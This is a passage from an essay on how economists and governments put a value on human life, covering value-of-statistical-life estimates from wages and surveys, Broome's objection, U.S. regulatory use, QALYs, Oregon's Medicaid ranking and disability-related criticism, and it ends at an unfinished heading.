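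None of this protects against wrong assumptions, such as that of a single strike. In a separate critique written at RAND, Alchian argued that such studies only show what follows from their assumptions and do not make decisions. Acquisition Talk's *B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian* (2018) recounts that he wanted the military to develop several alternative weapons as insurance, and accepted that critics could later call most of them useless.

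### What the Air Force paid to save pilots

Jack Carlson, a former Air Force fighter pilot, tried to infer the ratio from the service's past decisions. He finished his Harvard dissertation in 1963 under the economists Thomas Schelling and Arthur Smithies. Carlson thought lost earnings could serve as a first approximation, but he preferred to look for decisions in which people had actually traded lives against other things.

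Carlson found one in an emergency procedure. Some planes had a mechanism that gave pilots an artificial "feel" for the controls, and the Air Force manual specified when to eject and when to try to land if this mechanism failed. Following the manual would save some pilots, but the Air Force would lose more aircraft. From the value of the extra aircraft lost and the number of pilots saved, Carlson calculated that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at $270,000 or more. He thought the cost of training a pilot easily justified that figure.

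His other case was an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber. The Air Force had first estimated that designing it would cost $80 million. Carlson allowed for typical cost overruns, maintenance and depreciation, and assumed that the capsule would save between one and three lives a year. He got a value of at least $1.17 million to $9.0 million per life, which is very roughly $12 million to $95 million in today's prices.

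These figures are lower bounds because, as with the road barriers, approving a safety measure shows only that the buyer thought each life worth at least what it cost to save. The $270,000 and the $9.0 million are consistent, because an Air Force that valued a pilot at $10 million would have adopted both measures. The $9.0 million is the lower bound if the capsule turns out to be expensive and saves few people, not an upper limit.

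An upper bound on the value of a life has to come from a decision to let people die. Carlson mentioned dams whose construction was expected to kill more people than their flood control would save. The authorities built them anyway for the electricity and irrigation, so they must have valued each extra life lost at no more than the value of those benefits divided by the number of extra deaths.

The capsule figures are uncertain even as lower bounds. If the commanders expected the capsule to cost $80 million when they approved it, the unforeseen overruns aren't evidence of how much they valued pilots. Carlson pointed out that some of the money may have been spent to improve morale, because the capsule showed crews that the service valued them highly. He also noted that important decision-makers, such as General Curtis LeMay, had often been pilots and identified with the men at risk. In places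 he suggested that the Air Force might be overvaluing its pilots, in which case higher levels of government should review its choices. But even the lowest capsule figure is far above zero, and a commander who used it would reject plans A and B in the table.

Carlson also looked briefly at pilots, who accepted an added risk of death of between 2.3 and 4.6 in 1,000 a year for about $2,280 in extra pay. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but Carlson didn't do the division and left the $2,280 as the price of that risk. Banzhaf's explanation is that a price per life made sense for a commander, who deals in numbers of deaths across a whole force, but not for a pilot deciding for himself, who deals only in a risk. Five years later, Schelling proposed using such private choices to value public safety.

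## Valuing lives by willingness to pay: wages and surveys, from 1968

Schelling's essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" appeared in 1968 in a book on evaluating public spending. He set aside the worth of a human life as too "awesome" a question for economists and asked instead what it is worth to make death a little less likely. He then asked "Worth to whom?" and answered, as Banzhaf recounts, "the people who may die".

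People trade small risks against money all the time, by taking dangerous jobs or driving on old tyres, so they can judge what a safer road is worth to them. Economists who thought they were pricing lives had instead looked to officials for the price, as Carlson did with the Air Force, because hardly anyone would sell his own life to pay for a dam. Schelling compared safety with cola and Novocain, a dental anaesthetic. If nobody sold those, economists couldn't put an objective value on them either, at least until they asked people.

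Similar ideas had appeared before 1968. *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) credits Jacques Drèze with a 1962 model of what a person would pay to remove a one-time risk of death. Drèze published the model in French, and few English-speaking economists know it. In 1965 Gary Fromm suggested dividing such a payment by the risk, though he took the result to be the value of a human life.

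Schelling knew that an identified victim, like the girl in the well, moves people more than a statistic does. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Stafforini's collection of quotations, that people will swamp the post office with small change to pay for one girl's operation, but few will write a cheque when deteriorating hospitals cause slightly more deaths.

E. J. Mishan fitted the idea into welfare economics in 1971. The compensation test in cost-benefit analysis, also called the test for a potential Pareto improvement, values a gain at the most the gainer would pay for it. A safety programme slightly reduces each person's risk of death, so its benefit is the total they would all pay for that reduction, whatever they earn. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* considers a programme that would save ten lives among 100,000 people, cutting each person's risk by 1 in 10,000.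 If that cut is worth $500 to each person and costs $300 a head, the government could charge everyone $400, cover its costs and leave them all better off.

### Deriving the VSL

The formula for the VSL follows from one assumption, that people choose whatever gives them the highest expected utility. Write *p* for a person's chance of dying this year and *w* for wealth. Let U(w) be the utility of living with that wealth and V(w) the utility of dying and leaving it to heirs. Expected utility is then

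EU = (1 − p) × U(w) + p × V(w)

If the risk rises by a tiny amount d*p*, that much probability shifts from living to dying, and expected utility falls by [U(w) − V(w)] × d*p*. Now pay the person a small sum d*w*. An extra dollar adds U′(w) if the person lives and V′(w) if not, so expected utility rises by [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)] × d*w*. The payment exactly offsets the risk when the rise equals the fall, which gives

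VSL = dw/dp = [U(w) − V(w)] ÷ [(1 − p)U′(w) + pV′(w)]

The numerator is the difference in utility between living and dying, and the denominator is the expected utility of one more dollar. Viscusi (1993), in *The Value of Risks to Life and Health*, derives the same expression for workers facing injury. He points out that it requires only that people prefer health to injury and more money to less, so they needn't dislike financial gambles.

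Suppose a woman has no heirs, so that V is zero, and has $1 million to live on for the rest of her life. Suppose also that U(*w*) is *w* to the power 0.1 and the risk is close to zero. Her VSL is then *w* ÷ 0.1, or $10 million. If her wealth doubles, the utility of living rises by only 7 percent, but the utility of one more dollar falls by 46 percent, and her VSL doubles to $20 million. In this example, a richer person's VSL is higher mainly because she will miss the money less, and only slightly because her life is better. The same arithmetic produces the wide gaps in VSL between rich and poor countries.

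The VSL also rises with the risk. At a 50 percent chance of death, the woman with $1 million has a VSL of $20 million, because she is less likely to be alive to spend what she keeps. *Public Policy Toward Life Saving* (1979) and Linnerooth's *The Value of Human Life* (1979) both conclude that a government that follows willingness to pay will spend more per life on people in great danger, and so may save fewer lives in total. Broughel, in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, imagines a dying billionaire without heirs who would spend everything on a few more hours. The money has little other use to him, but it could save hundreds of other people. Agencies mostly avoid this problem by applying one average VSL to everyone.

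The VSL in the example is ten times the woman's wealth because I chose an exponent of 0.1. An exponent of 0.5 would have given a VSL of $2 million, so we can't estimate other people's VSLs by multiplying their earnings by ten. Linnerooth compared four economic models and found that two linked willingness to pay to lifetime earnings. Those two relied on an assumption about how lifetime utility depends on consumption that she considered unrealistic, and the two models with looser assumptions gave no such link. Researchers therefore have to measure what people will pay.

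### Reading the VSL from wages

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that dangerous or unpleasant jobs have to pay more to attract workers. Raw wage figures tend to hide this, because richer people buy more safety and the best jobs are often both safe and well paid. Researchers therefore use regressions to compare workers who are alike in education, experience, region and other respects but face different risks:

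wage = constant + effects of the worker's and job's other traits + b × risk

Suppose the risk variable counts deaths per 100,000 workers a year, and the regression gives *b* = $0.05. Each extra death per 100,000 is associated with five cents more in hourly pay, or $100 over a working year of 2,000 hours. Dividing $100 by the extra risk of 1 in 100,000 gives a VSL of $10 million.

Five cents is hard to detect among wages that differ by many dollars. Most attempts before the 1970s failed because researchers had only industry averages, not data on individual workers. Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen published the best-known early success in 1976. They matched about 900 men to insurers' figures on excess deaths in 37 occupations, and found that the men earned about $200 more a year for an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death. That put the VSL at about $200,000 in 1967 dollars, or roughly $2 million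 today. The insurers' figures covered deaths from any cause, on or off the job, so bartending appeared more dangerous than firefighting.

Later studies of ordinary blue-collar workers gave much higher values. Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley (1994), in *Health and Safety Regulation*, put them at around $3 million in the 1980s, against less than $1 million for workers in very risky jobs. Part of the difference arises because people who mind danger least tend to take very risky jobs, and Thaler and Rosen's men faced about ten times the average risk of a fatal work accident. Suppose a cautious clerk earns $40,000, and a roofer with the same skills earns $41,000 for an extra risk of 1 in 10,000. The $1,000 difference implies a VSL of $10 million, but the clerk might want $3,000 more to take the roofer's job. Wage studies also leave out children and most retired people, which matters for the later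 dispute over how the VSL varies with age.

Dangerous jobs are often also noisy, dirty or exhausting, and they cause injuries as well as deaths. If unpleasant conditions account for two of the five cents in the example, the true VSL is $6 million. According to Viscusi, few studies had included both fatal and nonfatal risks, partly because the two rise and fall together. Unrecorded differences between workers can also bias the result. Thomas Kniesner and colleagues (2012) dealt with these by following the same workers over several years, which removes the effect of anything about a person that stays constant. Their estimates fell between about $4 million and $10 million, a narrower range than in earlier studies.

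The Economic Policy Institute objects that the theory behind these studies assumes full employment. Someone whose only alternative is unemployment may take a dangerous job for no extra pay. The wage premium then reflects his weak bargaining position as much as his view of the danger, and the VSL comes out too low.

Workers may also misjudge the danger. People tend to overestimate rare risks and underestimate common ones, so they underestimate the difference in risk between a safe job and a dangerous one. A worker who perceives half the true increase in risk will ask for half the premium, and a researcher who divides that premium by the true increase will get half the VSL. Workers do learn, though. Viscusi estimated that removing all job hazards without changing wages would cut manufacturing workers' quit rate by about a third, and experienced workers in hazardous jobs earn larger premiums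 than new ones.

Researchers also mismeasure risk when they assign every worker the average for the industry. Random errors in measuring risk pull the estimated value of a life towards zero. In "Doubling the Estimated Value of Life" (1988), Michael Moore and Viscusi switched to a better count of workplace deaths and got an estimate about twice as large.

Publication bias pushes the other way. A regression can easily produce a negative VSL by chance. A researcher who gets one will suspect a mistake and try another specification, but may publish a $20 million estimate that is equally due to chance. Chris Doucouliagos and colleagues (2012) estimated that correcting for this would lower the average VSL from wage studies by 70 to 80 percent. Viscusi replied in 2018 that such large corrections came from using only each study's preferred estimate. He got a corrected VSL of $3.5 million from those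 estimates and $8.1 million from all the estimates the studies reported. His results suggest that publication bias is a smaller problem for the full set of estimates than for the preferred ones, which officials are most likely to use.

### Asking people directly

A survey avoids several of these problems because the researcher sets the risk and states it to respondents. Surveys can also include pensioners, and researchers have lately put similar questions to language models. Linnerooth describes an early American survey in which Jan Acton asked in 1973 what people would pay for emergency heart attack care. The answers implied a value of only $28,000 to $43,000 per expected life saved.

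In 1982 Michael Jones-Lee and two colleagues surveyed about 1,100 people across Britain. Respondents imagined that someone had given them £200 for a long coach trip abroad. One company charged £200, and its passengers had an 8-in-100,000 chance of dying on the journey. Interviewers asked respondents how much of their own money they would add to travel with a company whose risk was 4 in 100,000. An offer of £60 implied a VSL of £1.5 million, which is £60 divided by the 4-in-100,000 reduction in risk. In a passage that Broughel quotes, Jones-Lee and his colleagues defended the approach by arguing that public decisions should reflect the preferences of the people they affect.

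Respondents don't have to pay the £60, so they may exaggerate. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) collected 28 studies that compared hypothetical with real payments for various goods. In the median comparison, people said they would pay 1.35 times what they actually paid, and in a few the ratio was far higher. One remedy is to ask people how sure they are. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) offered a diabetes programme to some patients hypothetically and to others for real money, and the exaggeration disappeared when they counted only the hypothetical buyers who were "definitely sure". Nobody has an equally clean test of what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death.

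A more damaging fault is that the amounts people offer rise much less than the size of the risk cut. Since the VSL is a rate, a cut five times as large should be worth nearly five times as much. Alan Krupnick and colleagues (2002) asked people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario, what they would pay each year to reduce their risk of dying. People offered about C$380 a year for an annual cut of 1 in 10,000 and C$600 for a cut of 5 in 10,000, which imply VSLs of about C$3.8 million and C$1.2 million. A researcher can therefore triple the VSL by asking about a smaller risk cut.

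Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham (2001) showed some survey respondents an array of 25,000 dots to convey how small the risks were. The amounts these respondents said they would pay rose roughly in proportion to the reduction in risk, while the amounts given by people who saw no picture did not. This suggests that many respondents in ordinary surveys don't grasp the numbers, and that officials should check a survey's answers for this proportionality before using them.

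People also demand much more to accept a risk than they will pay to remove it, although the two sums should be about equal for tiny changes in risk. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that the average ratio of the first sum to the second was about 7 for all goods and about 10 for health and safety. Viscusi attributes the gap to an overreaction to newly announced risks, and thinks the overreaction is weaker among workers who know their jobs. He and Charles O'Connor gave workers at four chemical firms a warning label for a substance such as asbestos or TNT, told them the substance would replace the chemicals they handled, and asked what wage they would require. Kniesner, Viscusi and James Ziliak (2014) found no significant gap between the pay that workers gained by moving to riskier jobs and the pay they gave up by moving to safer ones.

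If the gap in the surveys is real, the value placed on a life should depend on whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. A government that repeals a safety rule would have to count each extra death at several times the value it used when it adopted the rule.

### Broome's objection

*Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) objected to the basis of the method, starting from Mishan's own test, which sets the cost of a loss at whatever sum would compensate the loser. No sum can compensate a person for immediate death, since the dead can't spend it, so a project that kills a known person has an infinite cost. Mishan avoided this result by consulting people before anyone knows who will die, when each will accept a modest sum for a small risk. Broome thought that not knowing who will die could not make such a difference to the cost.

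He imagined that a computer has put the names of the victims in a sealed box. The project may pass if the box stays shut, but it fails by an infinite margin if officials open it. He also compared a project that will kill one known person with another that will kill a thousand unknown people, and the second ranks higher under Mishan's method. If people ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million, a country of 50 million could kill five of them at random and record no cost. In each case the government knows that somebody will die, and that no payment would be enough for that person.

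Broome concluded that money is a poor measure of death, not that life has infinite value. If no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, he wrote, nobody would think fine weather infinitely valuable, because roses are a poor measure of large losses. A compensation test can therefore never settle whether to carry out a project that will kill someone.

Three replies appeared in the same journal in 1979. James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued that only the costs people perceive when they choose can guide a choice. Viscusi and Joseph Aldy later took a similar view, defining the benefit of a safety policy as the reduced probability of death, not the lives it turns out to have saved. This definition works well for a road barrier, where nobody could find out whose lives were at stake, but badly for the sealed box, where officials could look and choose not to.

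A better answer is to correct the measure by multiplying each payment by the chance that its recipient will be alive to spend it. In an example along the lines of Hammitt and Treich, two people have $1 million each, value money in proportion to its amount, and have no heirs. A project gives each of them a 40 percent chance of dying, and each would want $667,000 in compensation, or $1.33 million in all. Then a test shows that one of them faces an 80 percent chance of death and the other is safe. The person at risk now wants $4 million and the other wants nothing, so the total compensation triples even though the expected number of deaths is still 0.8. With the correction, the total is $800,000 both before and after the test.

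Broome had seen this solution himself. He noted in his paper that a utilitarian would weight the infinite compensation by the zero value of money to a dead person, but he doubted that anyone could get a definite figure that way. In *How to value a person's life*, he describes money as a measuring rod whose length changes as the risk rises. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 the change is negligible, so the flaw has little effect on most VSL estimates. It matters when a project concentrates danger on a few people. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), Broome still objects to adding up willingness to pay without distributional weights.

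For policies that save lives, information can have the opposite effect. A group of 100,000 people might pay $10 million to avert one death among them, but a single person facing certain death can pay no more than she owns. Hammitt and Treich conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not systematically favour identified people over statistical ones. But Broome is still right that when a project kills someone, the analyst can't defend it by saying that compensation left nobody worse off.

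### The labelling rule of 1982

American regulators adopted the VSL because it helped them win an argument with the White House. In the 1970s their economists had thought it politically impossible to value lives, so they had counted the "costs of death" instead, meaning lost earnings and medical bills. In February 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to show, as far as the law allowed, that a rule's benefits outweighed its costs, and to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Department of Labor's *Thorne Auchter Administration, 1981-1984* says this order became the "keystone" of his programme of regulatory relief.

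Thorne Auchter, a construction executive, took over the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that year. He set up a group to write a new rule on labelling hazardous substances, to replace a Carter-era proposal, according to the department's history as quoted in *Ronald Reagan's Workplace Safety Legacy* (Barab, 2017). OSHA's analysis found that the new rule's benefits exceeded its costs. OMB replied that OSHA had overestimated how much the rule would reduce risk, concluded that the costs exceeded the benefits, and rejected the rule in 1982. OSHA appealed to a task force under Vice President Bush, and Viscusi analysed the dispute.

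Labels would prevent injuries and disabling illnesses as well as cancers, so Viscusi converted everything into equivalents of one injury that costs a worker at least a day's work. He counted a cancer as 20 such injuries and a disabling illness as either one or five. After subtracting the benefits already in dollars, the rule would cost about $2.6 billion. He then calculated the cost per injury prevented under OMB's assumption that labels would reduce harm by 5 percent and OSHA's that they would reduce it by 10 percent:

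| Reduction in harm | Disabling illness counted as | Cost per equivalent injury prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (OMB) | 1 injury | $27,900 |
| 10 percent (OSHA) | 1 injury | $14,000 |
| 5 percent (OMB) | 5 injuries | $10,700 |
| 10 percent (OSHA) | 5 injuries | $5,300 |

Wage studies suggested that workers valued avoiding one such injury at $23,000 to $35,000. The rule therefore passed easily in three cases, and in the fourth it failed only near the bottom of that range. Counting each cancer as 20 injuries valued it at $460,000 to $700,000, well below the $3 million that wage studies implied for a typical worker's death, so a heavier weight would have strengthened the case for the rule.

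The Secretary of Labor took the analysis as support for the rule, but Christopher DeMuth, who ran OMB's regulatory reviews, was not fully persuaded. OSHA issued the rule in 1983, and a lawyer later told the Supreme Court that it required labels, safety data sheets, training and written hazard programmes. The analysis may not have been decisive, because unions and chemical companies both wanted the rule. The companies preferred one national standard to a different label for every state.

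The dispute had a larger effect on how agencies counted benefits. Viscusi and colleagues estimate that replacing lost earnings with the VSL raised the measured value of health benefits about tenfold. For example, the measured benefits of a rule that averts ten deaths a year might rise from $3 million to $30 million. The order was meant to restrain regulation, but it gave agencies a reason to adopt a figure that justified more of it. Viscusi and colleagues argue that agencies adopted the VSL mainly because it made their rules look better, not because they were convinced by the theory.

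The change was uneven. The Federal Aviation Administration kept valuing lives by earnings, and in one case dismissed repairs to the DC-10 airliner that a VSL would have justified. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a review for ACUS, the body that advises the government on administrative procedure, quotes an EPA official who told Congress in 1985 that the agency's $1 million per life was "in essence an arbitrary figure". OMB did not use the VSL as a ceiling either. Of the rules Viscusi and colleagues list, it rejected none that cost less than $142 million per life saved.

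### Today's official figures

The Department of Transportation's current VSL is $14.2 million and the EPA's is $10.7 million. They differ partly because the EPA's figure is in 2022 dollars. The rest of the gap comes mostly from the studies each agency used. The EPA's figure is based on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from wages and five from surveys. They averaged $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, which is $10.7 million when adjusted only for inflation. The Department of Transportation started from nine newer wage studies that used a full census of workplace deaths. These averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, and the department raises the figure each year for inflation and growth in real earnings.

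Both agencies apply their figure to everyone, rich or poor. Broughel points out that the figure then no longer reflects people's own preferences, though reflecting them was the method's main justification. Suppose a rule costs each household $100 and cuts its risk of a death by 1 in 100,000. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefit equals the cost. A poor family that would pay only $30 for the same safety is $70 worse off if it bears the full cost, but better off if someone else pays.

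## Quality-adjusted life years and disabled people, from 1990

A health service with a fixed budget can avoid putting a price on life by asking which treatments bring the most health for the money. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) lets it compare a drug that lengthens life with an operation that improves life without lengthening it. This requires a score for every state of health, and most of the scores come from people who have never been in the state they are judging.

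### How researchers score a state of health

In a time trade-off, a respondent imagines living for ten years in some state, such as constant moderate pain, and says how many years in full health would be just as good. An answer of seven gives the state a score of 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in that state for certain and taking a treatment that brings either full health or immediate death. If the two options seem equally good when the chance of full health is 80 percent, the score is 0.8. The gamble tends to give higher scores because most people dislike risking death, so the choice of method can change how a treatment ranks.

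Patients in drug trials usually fill in a questionnaire instead. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what medicines the health service in England should pay for, prefers one called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. As NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains, a formula called a value set turns the answers into a score, and researchers build the formula from the public's views.

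Paul Dolan published the value set that NICE used for many years in 1997, from time trade-off interviews with about 3,000 British adults. Any problem at all costs 0.081. Some difficulty with walking costs a further 0.069, with washing or dressing 0.104, and with usual activities 0.036, while moderate pain costs 0.123. A woman with all four problems therefore scores

1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.104 − 0.036 − 0.123 = 0.587

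or about 0.6. The worst possible answers give −0.594, which means that the public thought such a life worse than being dead.

Suppose that a heart drug costing £240,000 would give this woman ten more years in her usual state. She would gain 6 QALYs, at £40,000 each. A man with the same heart disease and no other problems would gain 10 QALYs, at £24,000 each. Under a limit of £30,000 per QALY, the drug is worth buying for him but not for her, however much she wants to live. Giving ten more years to five people like her counts the same as giving ten more years to three people like him. NICE judges a drug for a whole group of patients, so in practice the lower weight on disabled people's years mainly affects drugs for illnesses that leave people disabled.

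Some disabilities also shorten life. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* compares non-disabled people who would live 20 years at a quality-of-life score of 1 with disabled people who would live 15 years at 0.8. Treating nine non-disabled people and one disabled person yields 192 QALYs, while treating five of each yields 160. Treating a disabled person yields 8 fewer QALYs than treating a non-disabled person, 5 because of the shorter life and 3 because of the lower score. A critic of QALYs can object to the reduction for the lower score while accepting the reduction for the shorter life.

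### Oregon's list

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died that December while his family was raising money for a bone marrow transplant. The legislature had no method for making such choices, so it set up a commission to rank treatments. The state would cover everything above a cutoff on the list and use the savings to insure more people.

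The commission produced its first list in 1990, with more than 1,600 entries. It divided the cost of each treatment by the health it would bring, using quality scores from a telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians. The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in 1991:

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in score | Years of benefit | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $119 |
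| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 |
| Splint for a painful jaw joint | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | $123 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123 |

The list put tooth capping just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the mother, and jaw splints just above appendectomies. (The first two costs per QALY are in the wrong order because the gains are rounded.) The state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one ectopic pregnancy operation, and either choice would gain about 34 QALYs. Hadorn thought people would reject this equivalence because they feel a duty to rescue anyone whose life is in danger, such as the girl in the well.

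The orderings were weaker evidence against QALYs than they seemed. All four treatments cost so little for the benefit they gave that any sensible budget would have covered them. Oregon's data were also poor. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found almost no correlation (−0.08).

The commissioners abandoned the formula. They sorted treatments into 17 categories, put those that prevent death and bring full recovery near the top, and then moved individual entries by hand. The new list had 709 entries, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that it ran from bacterial pneumonia at the top to babies born without brains at the bottom. Its correlation with published cost-effectiveness was 0.39, higher than that of the list produced by the formula.

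Oregon needed federal permission to use the list. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS 1992) refused on 3 August, a few days after parts of the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. It found considerable evidence that the ranking rested on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. People without a disability systematically underrate life with one, and Oregon's commission had noticed that people who had experienced a problem rated it less severe than those who hadn't did. The state's lawyers replied that the survey's effect was limited, but by Oregon's own analysis, replacing the survey's scores with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one of them by 161.

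HHS also objected to some of the commissioners' manual changes. The commissioners had put liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis at line 690, below the cutoff, and transplants for other cirrhosis at line 366, without medical evidence for the difference. This objection and the one about the survey were sound, but HHS went too far in telling Oregon to ignore the "ability to function". Restoring function is the main reason to replace a hip, so the operation would be hard to justify under a ranking that ignored it.

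The Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993, although NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?* notes that the administration still had concerns about the disability law. Oregon kept using QALYs for decades. The National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022) reports that the state's health plan confirmed it was still using them. Two years later, a legislative committee voted for a bill to ban them from the list, as a witness recalled in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

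### Double jeopardy

The British philosopher John Harris had attacked QALYs before Oregon drew up its list. *QALYfying the value of life* (Harris, 1987) accepts them for choosing between treatments for one patient, but not for choosing between patients. If a patient would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort, the doctor should aim for the healthy year. It doesn't follow that the patient should die so that somebody else can have a healthy year. The time trade-off compares years within one life, so it can't show whose life to save.

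Harris imagines an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia and a second patient who would have about five years in perfect health. Suppose the accident victim would live for 12 years with a quality-of-life score of 0.4. Treating him would yield 4.8 QALYs and treating the second patient would yield 5, so the second patient gets the treatment, even if both want equally to live. Harris calls this double jeopardy because the accident leaves the victim with a poor quality of life, and the low score then counts against him when he needs rescue.

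Harris wanted doctors to save as many lives as they could, regardless of the number of life-years. In another of his examples, George would gain seven years from an operation, while six other people would gain one year each from operations costing a fifth as much apiece. Maximising QALYs favours George. Harris complains that this sacrifices six lives for one, but at the prices he gives, the money for George's operation would pay for only five of the others. His alternative has awkward results too, such as saving two people for a year each rather than one person for forty years. Harris grants that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, but leaves that judgment to the patient.

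Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson replied in 1995 by considering what rule people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be, a test from the philosopher John Rawls. Suppose two dying patients need a drug and there is only one dose. One would live ten years at a quality-of-life score of 1, the other ten years at 0.6. A person with an even chance of being either expects 5 QALYs if the first patient gets the dose, 3 if the second gets it, and 4 if a coin toss decides, so a self-interested person would choose to give it to the first. In *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* (1995), Harris maintained that QALYs remain open to his charge of double jeopardy. The rejoinder, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, defends allocating care by how much it could improve the length and quality of life.

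The test gives this result only if 0.6 measures how much the second patient's life is worth to him. If he would lose as much by dying as the first patient would, a self-interested chooser has no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Much of the dispute therefore depends on where the 0.6 came from.

### Whose ratings count

Disabled people often rate their own lives higher than the public rates them. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 Americans with serious disabilities, and more than half called their quality of life good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger named this the disability paradox.

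One explanation is that the public misjudges what life with an illness or disability is like. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people, and asked about their moods several times a day for a week. The two groups were about equally happy, but the healthy people predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis. They probably imagined the shock of falling ill and overlooked how people adjust.

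Another explanation is that patients make the best of a bad situation. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) asked people about living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Current patients rated it much higher than the public did. Former patients, whose surgeons had reconnected the bowel, rated it about as low as the public. They had lived with a colostomy, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation, unless they had forgotten what it was like.

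Adaptation is not always a reason to discount what patients say. If a woman who loses her sight learns Braille, changes jobs and makes new friends, her life really has improved since she went blind. If she has only stopped hoping for things she can't have, her contentment is weaker evidence that she has lost little. Most surveys can't tell these cases apart. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* followed disabled Australians over time and concluded that there is no disability paradox, since some disabled people fare better than others. But it used a score that already includes preference weights for health states, so it can't show whether those weights are right.

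ISPOR's *Disability and Health State Utility Values* argues that researchers should ask disabled people for these values. It compares the usual practice of surveying the general public to interviewing a majority group about a minority's experiences, and adds that a general sample includes too few disabled people to make up for this. NICE asks a representative sample of the public. The usual defence is that taxpayers pay for the health service and any of them may need it.

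When the decision is whether to save someone's life, there is a stronger case for using the patient's own rating, because the patient is the one who may die. But using patients' ratings for every decision would have a drawback for disabled people too.

### A higher score makes a cure worth less

If a disabled woman's quality of life is scored at 0.6, saving her life for ten years gains 6 QALYs, and curing her disability for ten years that she would live anyway gains 4. If researchers score her life at 0.9 instead, saving it gains 9 QALYs but the cure gains only 1. At £30,000 per QALY, the most the health service would pay for the cure falls from £120,000 to £30,000, and to nothing if her score is 1.

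NICE has recently run into this problem. Its new British value set generally gives higher scores than Dolan's, and NICE commissioned a test of how the new scores would have affected 39 past decisions. For drugs that treat non-cancer conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis without lengthening life, the median cost per QALY rose by 59 percent, which would take a drug from £20,000 to £31,800. Cancer drugs became 12 percent cheaper per QALY because the years they add count for more under the new scores.

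NICE acknowledged that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but considered the new scores more accurate. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. Lamb works for the drug companies' trade association, which found a similar pattern in 71 appraisals and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines.

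Defenders of QALYs point out that treatments get credit for improving disabled people's lives. In *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues looked at published analyses of arthritis, diabetes and kidney disease. In 9 of 11, the disabled patients gained more QALYs or had a better cost-effectiveness result than the others. This is good evidence against a general bias. But a treatment for arthritis can often reduce the disability itself, so the result is much weaker evidence about someone with a permanent disability who needs a drug only to stay alive.

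Defenders of the QALY also argue that rationing continues without such a measure. ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY*, from an American institute that assesses drug prices, points out that high prices already keep people from getting care, especially disabled people. Before Oregon published its list and caused an outcry, other states had removed thousands of families from Medicaid with little protest.

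### Ventilators in 2020

In March 2020, American hospitals feared running out of ventilators for Covid-19 patients. Disability groups complained to HHS's civil rights office about the rationing plans of Washington, Alabama and other states. Alabama's 2010 plan said that people with severe intellectual disabilities, advanced dementia or severe brain injuries might be poor candidates for a ventilator. On 28 March the office warned that providers must not deny care because of stereotypes or judgments about a disabled person's quality of life or worth.

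Alabama dropped the old criteria within two weeks. Tennessee and Utah revised their plans that summer so that doctors would consider a patient's chance of surviving the immediate illness, not how long the patient might live afterwards. But a common score for short-term survival includes a test of consciousness that gives points for speech, so it may underestimate the chances of a patient with cerebral palsy who can't speak clearly. The revised plans let doctors adjust for such disabilities.

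On 20 March 2020, NICE told doctors to assess adults with a frailty scale that treats needing help with personal care as a sign of frailty. A healthy young man with a learning disability who needed such help could score as frail. Disability groups protested, and within a week NICE told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities.

A ban on QALYs would not have stopped these rules, because none of them used QALYs. The states and NICE had published their criteria, so the groups could object before anyone was refused a ventilator, which they could not have done if doctors had been acting on unwritten preferences.

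### American limits and the British threshold

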